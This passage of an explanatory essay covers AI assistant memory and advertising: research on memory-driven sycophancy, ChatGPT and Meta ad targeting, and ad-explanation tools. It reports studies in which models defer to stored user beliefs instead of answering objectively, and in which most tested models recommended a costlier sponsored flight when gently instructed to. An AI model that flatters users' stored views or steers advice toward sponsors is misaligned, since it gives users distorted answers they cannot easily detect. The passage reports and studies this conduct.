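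Pulipaka and colleagues report far higher rates. On 200 questions that called for an objective answer, the median model deferred to a stored belief or trait 97.8% of the time. The researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so this figure doesn't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. They also counted a question as failed if any of three answers was sycophantic. If the tries were independent, a model with a 60% chance of failing on each try would fail about 94% of the questions. The comparison between models is more informative. GPT-5.2 failed on 59% of the questions, while three models failed on all of them. Turning the memories off substantially reduced the failures, so the memories contributed to them.

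Using fewer memories can reduce sycophancy, but it can also keep an assistant from using memories that would help. When Pulipaka and colleagues passed on only the memories that closely matched the question, the average rate of sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%. But the rate of failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%, which would defeat the purpose of having a memory.

Correcting the memory page may not help either, because a true memory can cause the problem. In Jain and colleagues' study, how well a model understood a student's personality was not significantly associated with how often it took the student's side. But better understanding made the problem worse on political topics, where students rated explanations of policies as closer to their own views when the model had understood those views, by up to half a point on a four-point scale. The advertising audits mostly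 looked for false entries, so they are a poor guide to this kind of harm.

Higher stakes could make people more willing to check their profiles than Facebook users were, but only if they notice the harm. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out that the belief a model favours may come from an earlier conversation rather than the current question. Users may also like sycophantic answers. CJR cites a 2026 paper in *Science* in which people rated them higher in quality and were more willing to use those models again.

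### Who pays for the assistant

Ad platforms had a reason to leave out details that might put people off an ad. A company that funds its assistant through subscriptions has less reason to hide the information it holds about users, since no advertiser is paying to use it. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that Anthropic says Claude will stay free of ads and advertisers will not influence its answers. But a company that sells subscriptions still wants people to come back, and the *Science* result suggests that agreeable answers help bring them back. OpenAI's memory summary is also incomplete by design, even for paying users, so advertising can't be the only reason for an incomplete display.

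OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October, they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Ads appear on the Free plan and on Go, a cheaper paid plan, but not on the more expensive plans. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages.

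According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company matches everyone's ads to their current conversation, general location and language. If personalization is on, OpenAI can also use past chats, memories and the person's reactions to earlier ads. Help Net Security reported in August that ChatGPT's ads did not yet use memory and that OpenAI would ask people to opt in before using it. That report may describe countries where personalization had not begun, since OpenAI did not initially offer it in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

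ChatGPT now also has an ad-preference page and ad explanations. Users can see a history of their ads and a list of topics that OpenAI uses to make ads more relevant, and "About this ad" shows why they got a particular ad. Deleting the ad data clears the history and topics but not the chats. Suppose Dana once chatted with ChatGPT about dog beds. If Dana clears "Pets" but leaves "Past chats and memory" on, that old chat could still lead to dog-food ads. Dana can turn that setting off, but the current conversation will still influence which ads appear.

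Advertisers can also reach people by uploading lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers. Cox (2026) explored these options in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* by buying two ads for the news site 404 Media. An advertiser needs a list of more than 25,000 entries to target the people on it, and can use a shorter list only to exclude people. OpenAI told Cox that being on a list does not by itself cause an ad to appear. OpenAI's help page includes "targeting selections" among the things that determine an ad, but does not include uploaded contact details in its list of user signals.

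Nobody seems to have tested whether "About this ad" reveals such a list. Researchers could buy ads to find out, as Andreou and colleagues did on Facebook, although the 25,000-entry minimum would make it harder to reach a small group of volunteers. Even a candid explanation may be hard to write. According to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026), a language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation and helps select the ad. This is AI-mediated targeting, which also made Facebook's explanations less informative.

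As with Facebook's ads, some patterns in ChatGPT's ads appear only across many accounts. For *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* (2026), Lurie, Encarnación and colleagues ran 91 simulated accounts representing people from neighbourhoods with different incomes, and collected 3,602 ads. The odds of seeing an ad fell by about 2% for each additional $1,000 in median household income, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. That compounds to about 18% over a $10,000 difference. The study can't explain why, and it doesn't show that OpenAI targets poorer people on purpose.

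OpenAI says that ads run on separate systems and do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and Lurie and colleagues found that the ads were clearly separated from the text of the answers. This separation depends on the company's choices. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that in an earlier study by Wu and colleagues, most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much when their instructions gently encouraged them to. If a company gave such instructions to an assistant with a memory, a wrong belief about a user could affect both the assistant's advice and the sales pitch inside it.

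Since 16 December 2025, Meta has fed people's conversations with its AI assistant into their ad profiles, using them to choose ads and posts on Facebook and Instagram in most regions. In Meta's (2025) example, someone who chats about hiking may see ads for hiking boots. Users can't opt out, according to *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* (Nusca, 2025). Meta says it does not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics to show people ads, but it makes no such promise about recommended posts in its announcement.

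Meta directs people who want to make corrections to its ad preferences and feed controls. If Dana asks Meta AI about dog beds and then sees dog-food ads, she has the same tools Facebook users already had, including the "See less" control that had no significant effect in Castleman and Korolova's study. The evidence from advertising is therefore a much better guide to Meta's use of these conversations than to an assistant that uses conversations only to write its own answers.
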